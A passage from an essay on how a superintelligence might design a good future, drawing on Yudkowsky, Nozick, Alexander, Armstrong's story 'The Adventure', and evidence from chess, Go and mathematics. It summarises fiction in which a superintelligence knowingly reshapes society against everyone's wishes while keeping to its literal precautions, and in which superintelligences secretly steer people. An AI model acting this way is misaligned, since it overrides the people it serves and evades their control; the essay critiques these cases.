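The argument from complexity also counts only against partners with simple minds. A superintelligence could create a partner with a mind as rich as any human's, who had moods and opinions and sometimes argued. Yudkowsky published "Failed Utopia #4-2", a short story about that possibility, the next day.

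In the story, Stephen Grass wakes up in a stone cell. His body is younger, and a fingertip he lost years ago is back. He finds the most beautiful woman he has ever seen there with him, along with a withered figure that turns out to be a superintelligence. Its programmer wanted people to be happy and gave it 107 precautions, including never lying and never tampering with anyone's mind. It has worked out that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, so it has moved all the men to Mars, sent the women to a distant place, and created ideal partners for both. These partners are conscious people, and Stephen's is horrified by what has happened to him. He won't see his wife or daughter for decades, and by then his wife will have found someone else.

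The superintelligence knows that nobody would have wanted it to do this, but none of the 107 precautions makes it care. One of them makes it shut down when 90 percent of humanity wants it dead, which happens within minutes. Its changes remain in place, and it expects people to be considerably happier in about a week.

Yudkowsky wrote the story to show how badly a superintelligence could go wrong by getting human values almost right. The story also reveals a gap in his rule about environments and minds. The superintelligence obeys the rule, since it never edits Stephen's love for his wife, but it puts him in a place where that love is unlikely to survive. A designer who wants to protect people's attachments therefore has to consider how a new environment will affect those attachments, as well as whether anyone's mind has been edited.

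Many readers disagreed that this utopia had failed. It has no ageing or murder, and everyone in it has a loving partner. Some said they would choose it over the present world. Yudkowsky was shocked by how many people defended it, but said he would probably choose it too, because people are dying now and the change would allow time to build something better. He and his readers were partly answering different questions, since a world can be better than ours and still be a terrible use of the power to make any world at all.

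Others thought the story was flawed. In *Seq Rerun Failed Utopia #4-2*, a later discussion on LessWrong, one critic complained that the story treats everybody as heterosexual and women as useful only for romance. Even a five-year-old, the critic said, would ask about friends who are girls. A defender replied that the superintelligence is supposed to be wrong, and that a man in shock would naturally think of his wife first. That excuses Stephen, but the critic's objection to the plan is better than his, because perfect partners can't replace a sister or a colleague, just as Bostrom's robot copy couldn't replace a parent.

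Another reader in the same discussion disliked the idea of creating conscious beings for an explicit purpose. That objection applies to the ideal partners as well as to the people who don't mind losing. Stephen at least had a life of his own before the superintelligence interfered, whereas the woman in the cell had been created five minutes earlier to be his partner.

### One society or thousands

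A designer who won't manufacture companions has to let people find their own, and those people will want very different lives. Karnofsky says in *Visualizing Utopia* that descriptions of utopia tend to recommend particular lifestyles and daily activities, which makes them sound totalitarian. People will differ, for example, in how much difficulty they want. One person might like to farm by hand through a hard winter, while her brother would prefer warm rooms and chess.

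Suppose people's preferred difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 10. If one society sets the difficulty at 5 for everyone, people are on average 2.5 points away from what they want. Five societies set at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would cut that to half a point, if everybody moved to the one closest to their preference.

Yudkowsky's stable rules apply to everyone, but they don't have to set one level of difficulty. They could leave farming unregulated and let the sister farm. But some difficulties exist only if a whole group accepts them. She can't live in a village where people depend on each other for the harvest if her neighbours get their bread from machines.

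Nozick proposed a system for choosing between societies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the book that contains his experience machine. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Picasso, Moses and Henry Ford, and doubted that one kind of life could be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found any community they like, join any that will have them, and leave. The framework protects individual freedom, but a community inside it may be as strict as its members will tolerate. Nozick thought people were too complicated for anyone to design the right society for them in advance, so it would be better to let them try many and abandon the bad ones.

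Being free to leave a society also limits what anyone in it can demand. Nozick imagined people creating worlds in their heads and moving into them. Somebody might create a world in which everyone serves him, but the servants would leave, because they could create worlds of their own. Status is limited in the same way, since a man who wants to be the best of 50 needs 49 people who would rather live with him than somewhere else.

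The weakness is that communities can also refuse people. Today a baker or a nurse has something to offer, but in a solved world members could offer each other little except company. Someone whose company nobody enjoys would be free to leave any community but would not be welcome in another.

Scott Alexander's 2014 blog post "Archipelago" imagines a world where people can choose between societies. A wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group of like-minded friends large enough to start a colony. Conservatives settle islands with strict moral rules, and other groups settle islands with the opposite rules. A central government stops the islands from attacking or polluting one another, and above all guarantees that anyone can leave. This government has to do more than permit people to leave, because they can't go to an island they have never heard of, or go anywhere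 if their neighbours lock up the boats.

| Arrangement | Who sets the difficulty of a life | Who fares badly |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rules for all | Whoever writes the rules, and then each person alone | People who want a difficulty that needs a whole group |
| Nozick's framework | Each community, as long as members stay | People no community wants |
| Alexander's Archipelago | Each island, within limits set by a central government | People whose families want different islands |

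In a solved world, machines could supply the islands, the ships and houses for new arrivals. *Dunbar's Function* says that people now stay in large organizations they dislike partly because equipment is expensive and leaving would cut them off from their contacts. Machines would remove the expense but not the loss of contacts. If a sister leaves to farm and her brother leaves to play chess, they may see each other twice a year. Over a century, free choice could separate as many families as the superintelligence does in Yudkowsky's story. But the sister would know what she was giving up, and she could go back.

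She would also always know she could go back. An easier island nearby is like the corridor in Yudkowsky's game, which the player refuses to take but can't forget. Removing the ships would make her winter feel more serious, but it would also trap anyone on the farm who changed their mind.

### A child in the hard valley

Ruth's parents belong to a group that settles in a remote valley, farms by hand and uses only the medicine of 1900. They chose this life freely and know the risks, but Ruth is born into it without a choice.

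In the United States around 1900, roughly one child in five died before age five. If the valley keeps to its rule, it will lose about 20 of its first 100 children to illnesses that a machine could cure in an afternoon. Free exit doesn't help them, because a sick three-year-old can't leave alone. Nozick admitted that children were a difficult problem for his framework. He thought somebody had to make sure they learned about other ways of life, but he noted that their parents might have moved away precisely to prevent that.

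A reasonable rule is to sort hardships by whether Ruth could undo their effects later. Cold mornings, heavy chores and repairing her own boots leave her free to live differently at 20, and may even make her better at it. If she dies, or never learns to read, she doesn't have that freedom. So the valley's children may grow up with cold and chores, but a doctor with modern medicine must treat them, and somebody must teach them enough to manage elsewhere.

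Ruth's parents would lose some of their sense of purpose, as Alexander's imagined Amish would if machines fed their children. But they can still risk their own lives, and making their work feel important does not justify Ruth's death.

The designer then has to decide when and how she may leave. The real Amish provide some evidence. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William O. Douglas objected that the court had heard the wishes of only one of the three children. The Amish do leave the final decision to the young, about 85 percent of whom stay. People join the church through adult baptism and may be shunned only if they leave after it.

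That figure may mean that most young people like the life, or that leaving looks impossible to them with only eight years of school and a family on the farm. To tell the two apart, the valley could send every 16-year-old to live outside for a year, with a host family, a school place and free visits home. If most of them came back, that would be much better evidence that they wanted to live there. Ruth should also be able to leave later, since people may not realize until 30 that they made the wrong choice at 17.

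A child born on the easy island didn't choose it either. At 18 she may want a hard life but lack the patience to learn how to milk a cow. She should get a year away too. But her childhood is less risky than one on the hard island, because nobody dies from having had too much help.

### Who has the right to choose

Somebody has to set the minimum standards for Ruth and send the doctor, even if the valley objects. Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence to make such decisions by following what humanity would want on reflection, a method he calls coherent extrapolated volition.

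Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains a person's volition with an example of two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. A superintelligence would extend this reasoning to everyone and to much harder questions, estimating what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together.

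It would then look for agreement, taking into account how strong and clear people's preferences are, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky wants the system to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, and to "listen carefully for 'no'". If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the system should shut down safely rather than guess.

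The superintelligence on Mars already knew what people would have wanted from it, so this method would have made it act on that knowledge. In Ruth's case, people would probably never agree on how hard life should be, however long they thought about it, so the system would have no mandate to close the valley. Nearly all of them might agree that the valley's children shouldn't die of curable diseases. The result could look a lot like Alexander's islands, with a short list of things no island may do.

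The objection is that nobody gave the designers authority to take away other people's options. Ruth's parents never agreed to obey an estimate of what they would think if they were wiser. Yudkowsky himself warns people against treating each other this way. He writes that a helper shouldn't go beyond what a friend would readily accept, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of meddling. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence needs different precautions, since it could predict far better. But Hanson's complaint that the designers would be imposing their own preference still applies, because they would decide how the superintelligence makes its predictions and whose wishes it counts.

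In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes how casually some of the people involved now treat the prospect of permanent rule by AI. Soon after moving to San Francisco, she met someone from a large AI company who expected an AI to rule humanity permanently and hoped it would be benevolent. He said he would have preferred a different outcome but saw no other, and that he was more afraid of everyone dying. Teslo complains that even the optimistic visions leave little room for people to govern themselves.

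Taken strictly, the objection would rule out every arrangement, including doing nothing, because Ruth's parents can take away all her options by accident if the designers leave the valley alone. The objection does show that designers should remove as few options as possible, for reasons they can state publicly, and in ways other people can reverse.

Interest in utopias of this modest kind is growing. *Principles for a New Utopianism* (Cave, 2026) argues that averting catastrophe isn't enough and that people must decide which changes they want from artificial general intelligence. Stephen Cave, who directs research on the future of intelligence at Cambridge, draws on the turmoil of the twentieth century and recommends a pragmatic utopianism "of humility and hope". The essay was published by the DeepMind Institute, which belongs to Google's AI company. This makes it more pressing to ask who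 should have the authority to decide, since most of the people who will live with the changes aren't building the machines.

Humility may result in a much worse future if good futures are rare. In *Better Futures*, a series published in 2025 by the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill wants people to think about how good the future will be as well as whether humanity survives. His model multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future if humanity survives. If the chance is 80 percent and the future would be worth 10 points out of 100, the expected value is 8 points. Eliminating every risk of extinction would raise it to 10, whereas making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80.

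In "No Easy Eutopia", one essay of the series, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that a future could seem wonderful and still lose most of its potential value through a single moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. They think this is likely if a future's value is the product of many factors. A world that got ten factors 90 percent right would then be worth only 35 percent of the best one. If the factors added up instead, it would be worth 90 percent. Nobody knows whether they multiply or add. Even if they multiply, people who only want a good place to live may be happy with 35 percent of an enormous amount.

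If the target really is small, thousands of communities choosing for themselves will mostly miss it. But a committee that chose one target now would probably miss as well, and everyone would have to live with its mistake. Forethought therefore recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state from which people could go on to reach a very good future, instead of trying to describe the ideal society in advance. One version is the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted, in which humanity makes itself safe and then takes its time to debate what a good life is.

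Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists ways to keep options open in the meantime, including preventing autocracy, putting off decisions about who governs space, and making any new global institutions explicitly temporary. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that an institution will end. Britain still has the income tax it brought back for three years in 1842, but the tax remains temporary in law, so Parliament has to vote for it again every year. Ruth's parents might find it easier to accept the doctor if the rule that sent him also had to win a vote.

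## Testing a design by describing ordinary life in it

Describing an ordinary day in Ruth's valley, such as a wet Tuesday in March, is an easy way to find mistakes in its design. A designer could settle every rule for the valley without knowing what anybody there does that day. *My favorite depiction of utopia* recommends this kind of description to anyone hoping for a transhuman future, because a concrete picture makes it easier to see where the future would fall short. Other people's pictures help too. In *Should we automate discussion about utopia?*, the blogger croissanthology lists several rules for utopia, such as not splitting up the sexes, and notes that each began as a reaction to what somebody else had imagined.

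Yudkowsky's first law in *31 Laws of Fun* is to describe a typical day for someone who has had time to get used to the utopia. The designer can then ask what that person wants, what stands in the way, and what happens if they fail.

Suppose Ruth came back to the valley after her year away and is now 40. One Tuesday she is sorting seed potatoes because she wants to breed one that survives late frosts. Each attempt takes a whole season, and the neighbour who owns the coldest field doesn't want her digging it up. If she fails, the village will eat turnips in bad years and the neighbour will gloat. It is a good sign that the designer can give details this specific. A designer who could say only that Ruth was happy and had everything she needed would be unable to describe her day.

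Writing the scene also shows how rules affect one another. Suppose a modern doctor travels to the valley to treat the children. If she lands a flying machine in the potato field, the children will talk about it for a month, and their parents will find it much harder to live as people did in 1900.

But the writer decides how the characters feel. Ruth enjoys her potatoes because the writer says she does, so a description of her pleasant Tuesday is only weak evidence that real people would like the valley. If nobody can write a convincing ordinary day there, that is stronger evidence against the design, although the writers may be at fault.

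### Relief, shock and changed minds

In a 1943 Christmas essay for the weekly *Tribune*, published under the pen name John Freeman, Orwell tried to explain why writers find it so hard to describe happiness convincingly. He thought Dickens was almost the only modern writer who could. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because for once they have enough to eat. Medieval poets were cheerful about spring because it meant fresh meat and green vegetables after months of salt pork. Utopian writers take a relief like this and make it permanent. Orwell compared them to a man with toothache who thinks happiness consists in not having toothache.

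Orwell's evidence is about what writers can describe, and a contrast doesn't have to involve misery. Ruth would be delighted with a frost-proof potato after six failures, even if nobody had ever starved. A designer could wrongly take the evidence as a reason to keep people hungry so that they enjoy their dinner. Orwell didn't want that, and hoped for a world in which Tiny Tim's tuberculous leg would be unthinkable.

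Orwell also thought it was a mistake to describe the good society in detail, because people can move in the right direction without knowing exactly where they will end up. That is sensible advice for a political movement, which can change its plans as it goes, but riskier for a designer whose plans a superintelligence might carry out within a week.

A description can also be too comfortable, since Yudkowsky expects a better world to shock us as ours would shock Benjamin Franklin. *Eutopia is Scary* points out that a film from 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and that people in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment. Yudkowsky therefore tried to invent a better world where he would feel out of place, by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. For example, his invented world has no textbooks, because they spoil scientific discoveries the way a friend might spoil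 the end of a film.

Yudkowsky warns that shock doesn't show an idea is right, because most possible changes would make the world worse. In an invented example, 10 of every 1,000 possible changes are improvements, and 8 of those 10 would shock a visitor, as would half of the other 990. Only 8 of the 503 shocking changes, or 1.6 percent, are improvements. Feeling comfortable is no better a guide, since only 2 of the 497 changes that wouldn't shock the visitor, or 0.4 percent, are improvements.

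It helps to ask what shocks the visitor. One reader thought that, apart from real evils such as nuclear bombs, Franklin would mostly be horrified by the loss of old taboos, such as the one against gay marriage. Another replied that people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values. The designer can ask whom the new custom hurts, since the strength of Franklin's reaction can't settle the disagreement.

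In *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), Yudkowsky complains that utopias and dystopias both let their authors feel they were right all along. He proposes writing one of each and then adding a "weirdtopia", a world that fits neither category and might be better than the utopia. He completes the science example himself and leaves readers to finish the others.

| Subject | Utopia | Dystopia | Weirdtopia |
|---|---|---|---|
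| Science | Everyone over nine understands evolution | The state bans stem cell research | Scientists keep discoveries secret so that others can make them again |
| Economy | Prices fall and anyone can start a business | Trade barriers and subsidies keep people poor | Accepting the products of other people's labour is a vice |
| Government | People debate well and then vote | A tyrant rigs the voting machines | A random citizen is president for a year without knowing it |

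The unwitting president is funny but doesn't seem to make anyone better off. Secret science is more promising, but describing an ordinary day shows that it makes sense only where machines already take care of anything urgent. Suppose an apprentice wants to know why her glue fails in damp weather. Nobody will tell her, and when she works it out four years later, she feels the thrill of discovery. But if she wanted to know why the village children kept dying of fever, withholding the answer for four years would be monstrous.

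The exercise encourages authors to change their minds, and the change may be for the worse. Yudkowsky found his own shocking world so seductive that he began to think abolishing textbooks might be a good idea. Someone who has worked hard to make an idea attractive is not the best judge of it. Yudkowsky also reminds readers that some of their existing beliefs are correct, and that it is sometimes better to be right than original.

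### The story missing from *Deep Utopia*

In his *Book Review*, Alexander's biggest complaint about *Deep Utopia* is that Bostrom included plenty of fiction but apparently set none of it in utopia. In one story, a fox wants to improve woodland society but makes no progress. In another, the world's richest man leaves his fortune to a space heater, and the trustees, unsure how to benefit an object with no preferences, install an AI in it.

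Alexander considers this an important failure because Bostrom's question is partly about stories. People who reject bliss as cheating want to know whether a life in utopia could still be satisfying as a whole. Bostrom analyses what would make it satisfying but never shows such a life. Alexander calls a story a "Near Mode" test, one that makes people think concretely, as they do about things close at hand. After reading the book, he could imagine sports, communities and rituals, but he wasn't sure he could combine them into a life that outsiders would recognize as happy and meaningful.

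One reviewer's difficulty doesn't show that such a life is impossible. But the lectures and handouts fill 468 pages, so there was room to describe an ordinary day.

### Grant's life in *The Adventure*

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already attempted a story of this kind, *The Adventure*, which he posted on LessWrong in February 2020. In *The challenge of writing utopia*, he explains that he wanted a world with no hidden flaw and no enemies. Banks, by contrast, kept the Culture interesting partly by giving it foreign enemies. Armstrong's inhabitants also had to be real people, including fanatics and internet trolls.

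The hero, Grant, dies old and in pain, and a cryonics company freezes him. Decades later, his granddaughter revives him as software in a simulated world, where superintelligences called the Powers oversee everything. She wakes him in the middle of a goblin chase, so that he notices he is alive before he has time to be terrified.

Grant soon demands full control of his own mind. He first makes himself more cautious, to guard against rash edits. He then notices more dangers, so he adds more caution, and ends up shivering in a fortress hundreds of kilometres wide that fires on any visitor. His granddaughter has to restore his old personality. This scene is the story's best test of a design because every step seems reasonable to Grant when he takes it.

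Most of the difficulty in his life comes from a rule that people can become whatever they want if they put in enough time and effort. To take part in the politics of the Eternal City, a partly simulated Rome, he and two friends must cross 100 kilometres of desert full of killer sandworms. He studies the worms for ten years first. Later, he spends nine years on a campaign to explore more of the solar system instead of concentrating on the stars. His final speech starts the traditional riot, and he eventually becomes the first man to walk on the dwarf planet Eris.

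The City also shows him a vision of an ordinary day there. He picks up some sharper chisels, chats to people in the street, and makes a small table for the old lady upstairs before a football match. It sounds delightful, but he faces almost no obstacles, and the worst that can happen is that she doesn't get a table. Nearly all the challenge is in the projects that take a decade.

People who fail in those projects lose years but not their lives. The Powers don't let anyone die in the riot. People in this world live several lives at once in separate copies. While one copy of Grant is crossing the desert, another asks his granddaughter to remove his capacity for suffering.

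The Powers can also make conflict less harmful by replacing a fight with a more enjoyable contest in which each side has the same chance of winning as it had in the fight. For example, a faction with a 30 percent chance of winning a war could have a 30 percent chance of winning a tournament instead. The losers might still distrust whoever calculated the odds.

One reader had gone back to the story for years because it described a place they might want to live. Another found the world unsatisfying because they wanted to do things in physical reality, without help and without knowing deep down that they were safe. Armstrong replied that the Powers could remove that knowledge, perhaps leaving a vague belief in providence. The same reader thought it quaint that people who could have any kind of mind still relied heavily on places, light and speech. Armstrong agreed that he could have been bolder,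 but said the story already contained too much explanation.

Six of Yudkowsky's laws give a rough score.

| Law | What happens in the story | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a typical day of someone used to the place | One ordinary day, in a vision, among many firsts and arrivals | ½ |
| People should get stronger over time | Grant goes from a bewildered old man to nearly a superintelligence | 1 |
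| Events should have lasting consequences | A friend from the desert becomes family, and his campaign leads to Eris | 1 |
| Change environments before minds | People eat sweets that give them confidence, bliss or a knowledge of Amharic | 0 |
| People should make their own destinies | His granddaughter predicts his breakdown, and the Powers arrange for people to choose well | 0 |
| Keep far superior minds out of people's way | The Powers mostly stay in the background, but nearly every unenhanced person has a much cleverer guardian | ½ |

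A score of three out of six is respectable, since Yudkowsky never showed that one world could satisfy all his laws. The zero for making one's own destiny is the most serious. On Eris, Grant discovers that Boon, the superintelligence in charge of the colony, is an enhanced version of his own mind. The Powers created it in the second he woke up, and it has sometimes acted as his secret guardian. Grant is grateful and merges with it. But he had worked for decades to get to Eris, and he never asks how much of that he did himself. A rule that guardians may sometimes help in secret looks much worse when it affects the achievement that matters most to somebody than it does in a constitution, where it might seem harmless.

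### Good to read and good to live in

Fiction is a biased test of a utopia because readers judge it with their present emotions. One result is Yudkowsky's rule that stories need pain, so Pearce's painless world would probably fail the test even if everyone in it flourished. *31 Laws of Fun* says that a real utopia could change people so that they don't mind being unnecessary, but that an author can't change human readers this way. One reader of *The Adventure* thought the best possible future would rewire nearly every mind for maximum bliss, and that people write about games and romance instead because bliss makes dull reading. That dullness isn't a good reason to reject such a future, though there are good arguments against it.

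Authors also leave out much of what makes a life good. After ten years of studying the sandworms, Grant finds them so fascinating that he would happily study them for another ten. Armstrong covers the decade in a few paragraphs because few readers would want more.

But readers may need less conflict than Orwell's essay suggests. A commenter on Armstrong's plans observed that most sitcoms and soap operas practically take place in utopia, since the characters are rarely in danger and mostly compete for small changes in social standing. Kenny Easwaran, in a comment in *Utopia links*, sees the film *Her* in a similar way. Its hero is recovering from a break-up and falls in love with his phone's operating system, but the world's bigger problems seem to have gone.

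Still, few people would want to live in a sitcom. A season of 24 episodes, each 22 minutes long, shows about nine hours of the characters' year, and something goes wrong in most episodes. The characters are awake for more than 5,800 hours that viewers never see. A designer has to make those hours good too, so the account of Ruth's Tuesday should include the long afternoon when she sorts potatoes and nothing else happens.

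## Testing a design against how people behave now

A writer can decide that Ruth enjoys her potatoes, but not how real people will feel when a machine outdoes them. Present evidence shows how people with ordinary minds respond when difficulty is optional, when somebody adjusts it for them, and when machines surpass them. This evidence covers only part of what a designer needs to know, but it can reveal mistakes that a well-written story would hide.

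### Chess after Deep Blue

Chess provides the longest record of how people respond when machines outplay them. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. According to *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), no elite player could now hope to win a single game against the best program. If people played mainly to be the best at chess, or to discover the truth about it, the game should have declined.

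Instead it grew. The pandemic cut membership of the American federation, US Chess, to about 52,000, a level last seen in 1983. In February 2023 membership passed 100,000 for the first time (US Chess, 2023), and it peaked at 117,716 in February 2024, according to US Chess' *FY 2024-25 Promotional Memberships Report*. Online growth was much faster. Chess.com had one million members in 2010, ten million in 2014 and 100 million in 2022, according to its page *Chess Stats*, and it has since reached 250 million (*Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members*, 2026).

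Most of those accounts are idle. In *The Board Report* (2026), the company counts 9.7 million users on an average day, about 4 percent of its members. But that was 17.7 percent more than a year earlier, so the growth isn't only in idle accounts.

People also watch humans play, although the machines play better.

| Event | Online audience |
|---|---|
| World championship match, 2021 | 613,000 at its peak |
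| World championship match, 2023 | 572,000 at its peak |
| Match to expose an alleged online cheat, 2021 | 1.25 million across several streams |
| Yearly computer championship | A few hundred at a time |

The first figure comes from Play Magnus Group's *Record Viewership for Chess as Magnus Carlsen Wins FIDE World Championship* (2021), the second from Statista's *Most popular live-streamed chess events worldwide as of April 2024* (2024), and the third from ChessTech's *Most watched top game* (2021). The last is an estimate in *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI* by Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, a Go teacher, who concludes that the value of such games comes from human drama rather than beautiful play. The case of the alleged cheat supports this fairly well, because viewers wanted to know whether he had lied even though he was a much weaker player than the champions.

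Chess organisers now add computer forecasts to their broadcasts. ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026) describes a broadcast that shows predicted moves and each player's chance of winning. So a forecast doesn't necessarily spoil a contest, at least while it leaves the result open.

The figures suggest that a game can flourish for decades after humans lose any hope of being the best at it, which gives some support to Suits's prediction that people would play games in utopia. They don't show that computers made chess popular, since lockdowns, streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* all brought in players.

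### Go before and after AlphaGo

Go players had less time to get used to the idea of computers beating them. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one, when many players still thought computers were years away from winning.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied how professional Go play changed by comparing 5.86 million moves from games between 1950 and 2021 with the moves that KataGo, a superhuman program, would have chosen. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance the player lost by not choosing KataGo's move.

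The quality of Go moves had hardly changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo. Afterward, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance each. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains would add up to very roughly 18 percentage points against somebody playing at the old standard.

Players also became more original. In each game, the researchers looked for the first move that produced a sequence nobody had played before, and found that it came earlier than the previous trend would predict. These new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, and the gap shrank to about 0.1 afterwards.

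Memorising the program's moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40 percent of the total, the rest had still improved. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which time nearly every game has reached a position that nobody has seen before.

The study stops at move 60, and a game of Go usually lasts more than 200. In the discussion of *How Go Players Disempower Themselves to AI*, one contributor claims that play after move 60 hasn't improved at all, which would suggest that people copy the machine's openings without understanding them. Another replies that the opening may simply be where the machine's ideas are easiest for humans to grasp. The study measures how well people play, so it can't show how much they enjoy it.

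Lee stopped enjoying Go after losing to AI. In The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), a reprinted New York Times interview, he said that losing had felt like the collapse of his entire world. He retired in 2019, explaining in Inquirer's *Go grandmaster says computers 'cannot be defeated'* that he wouldn't be at the top even if he became number one. He had thought of Go as an art that expressed a player's personality, but The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall* reports that he told Google Korea that learning the game from AI feels like looking at the answer sheet.

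Lee Sedol's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, was just as shocked by the match but still plays professionally and trains with AI. Lee Sedol runs a chain of Go schools for children and has invented board games. He no longer wants to compete, which is a real loss, but he clearly still cares about Go.

Ten years later, people found a way to make the contest between human and machine interesting again. In *Go Lives*, Lantz interviews a Go teacher about a July 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top player. Shin Jinseo started each game with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of about 18 points. Strong programs still win about 90 percent of such games against professionals. He lost the first game but won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, and received a car as his prize. The sponsors hope to repeat the match every year and to make KataGo stronger as humans improve. Everybody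 knew about the handicap, and nobody seems to have thought it made his victory fake.

### The students who looked

Vazquez Nuñez noticed a less conspicuous kind of cheating among ordinary players. In the account quoted in *We will happily disempower ourselves* (Collins, 2026), students at the school would start a normal online game and get stuck on a difficult or annoying move, and their eyes would drift to a second monitor, where a Go program was often already running. Most cheated out of curiosity and laziness; they weren't after prize money.

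The students took a shortcut like Yudkowsky's corridor. He worried that a visible shortcut would spoil a game even for people who refused to use it, but the students' behaviour suggests that many people wouldn't refuse. They had freely chosen Go and wanted to get better at it, and they still gave up the hard part when they could see help nearby.

According to a passage quoted in the discussion, cameras stopped almost all the cheating at online events, even though a determined cheat could easily have fooled them. So a designer may not need to make shortcuts like these impossible, and moving the program to another room might be enough.

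### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is a better test of a solved world than chess, though the test has only just begun. Chess players can ban computers from their games because nobody needs the result, but mathematicians can't do this so easily, since other people may want the theorem.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and no human has read it all. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be his field's equivalent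 of Move 37, the AlphaGo move against Lee Sedol that professionals first took for a mistake.

Many mathematicians are deeply unhappy about such results, according to De Toffoli and Duede (2026) in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. One reason is that the world may stop paying for human mathematicians. Others feel a loss that a salary wouldn't repair. Pagel (2026) describes her essay, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, as an existential crisis. *Math after AI* (2026) reports excitement among some mathematicians and grief among others, and its author feels both.

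Those who are least troubled tend to value something in the work other than the theorem. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematics, and theorems and proofs its residue. The mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about digesting proofs, which includes explaining them and finding the right version. He still thinks "some things are being lost", such as the romance of one person working alone for years on a great problem.

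Enjoyment is another motive that doesn't depend on beating machines. Boston Review's *Knowledge Collapse* (2026) reports that Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians do mathematics because they like it, and that Pierre Deligne was delighted to learn he could earn a living by playing. But both spoke years before AI could do research, so their remarks show what they valued, not how they would react if AI overtook them.

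| What somebody valued | What happened when machines got better |
|---|---|
| Being the best | It became impossible, and Lee retired |
| Being first to solve a great problem | It became much rarer in mathematics |
| Finding one's own way | It remained possible, but an answer sheet is always nearby |
| Beating other people | It survived, as long as the players keep machines out |
| Understanding | It survived, and machines may provide more to understand |
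| Being needed | It became uncertain, especially for the young |

In a letter that appears in *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), a young researcher expects AI to leave the pleasure of understanding intact but fears that it will soon make people like them useless.

This evidence is thin. It consists mostly of essays by people who felt strongly enough to write one, some within days of the Riemann proof. Nobody has counted how many mathematicians now work less or care less, and mathematicians can grieve without giving up.

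The consolations may not last either. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recalls an older consolation, from a 2014 book by Jordan Ellenberg, that mathematicians always move on to problems computers can't solve. That has become much harder to believe. Tao's proposal gives people useful work while machines write proofs that nobody understands. Once machines can also explain those proofs well, digesting them will be optional too, and a mathematician who wants to digest one unaided will be like Suits's citizen who does the crossword without looking up the solution.

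### Difficulty that somebody else adjusts

Game companies already use software that watches people and steers them, as the superintelligence would on a larger scale. In 2017 Su Xue and colleagues at Electronic Arts described a system for a mobile puzzle game that estimated how likely a player was to give up and used that estimate to choose an easier or harder version of a level. Players who got the adjusted levels played up to 9 percent more than other players. That increase matters to the company, but people may play longer without enjoying the game more.

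Telling players that one of them is getting help can change how the help feels. In 2014 Kathrin Gerling and colleagues had pairs compete in a dance game. Openly giving one dancer an easier task lowered self-esteem and made the pair feel less close. Hidden help raised self-esteem and narrowed the gap in scores without changing who won. In 2016 Ansgar Depping and colleagues told players of a shooting game that the weaker player was getting help with aiming. They found little sign that knowing this spoiled the experience. Visible help may hurt mostly when it makes someone look weak in front of a friend.

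Players sometimes like the idea that a game adjusts to them more than the adjustment itself. In 2015, Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns told some players of the survival game *Don't Starve* that it would adapt to them. It didn't, but those players reported being more absorbed than players who hadn't been told this.

People mind hidden changes to a game's difficulty much more when they have money at stake. In 2020 three players sued Electronic Arts, alleging that its football game FIFA secretly adjusted the difficulty to get them to buy more virtual footballers. The suspicion alone made them doubt every match they had lost. Electronic Arts denied the allegation, and the players dropped the case after the company let them question its engineers.

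These results suggest that secret help works best in the short run. But the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, and people who live in a world for centuries would probably discover the help. Shin Jinseo's handicap avoids this problem. His advantage was large and public, and the organisers settled it before the first move, so he could plan around it just as people plan around Yudkowsky's background rules.

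### Does matching challenge to skill make people happy?

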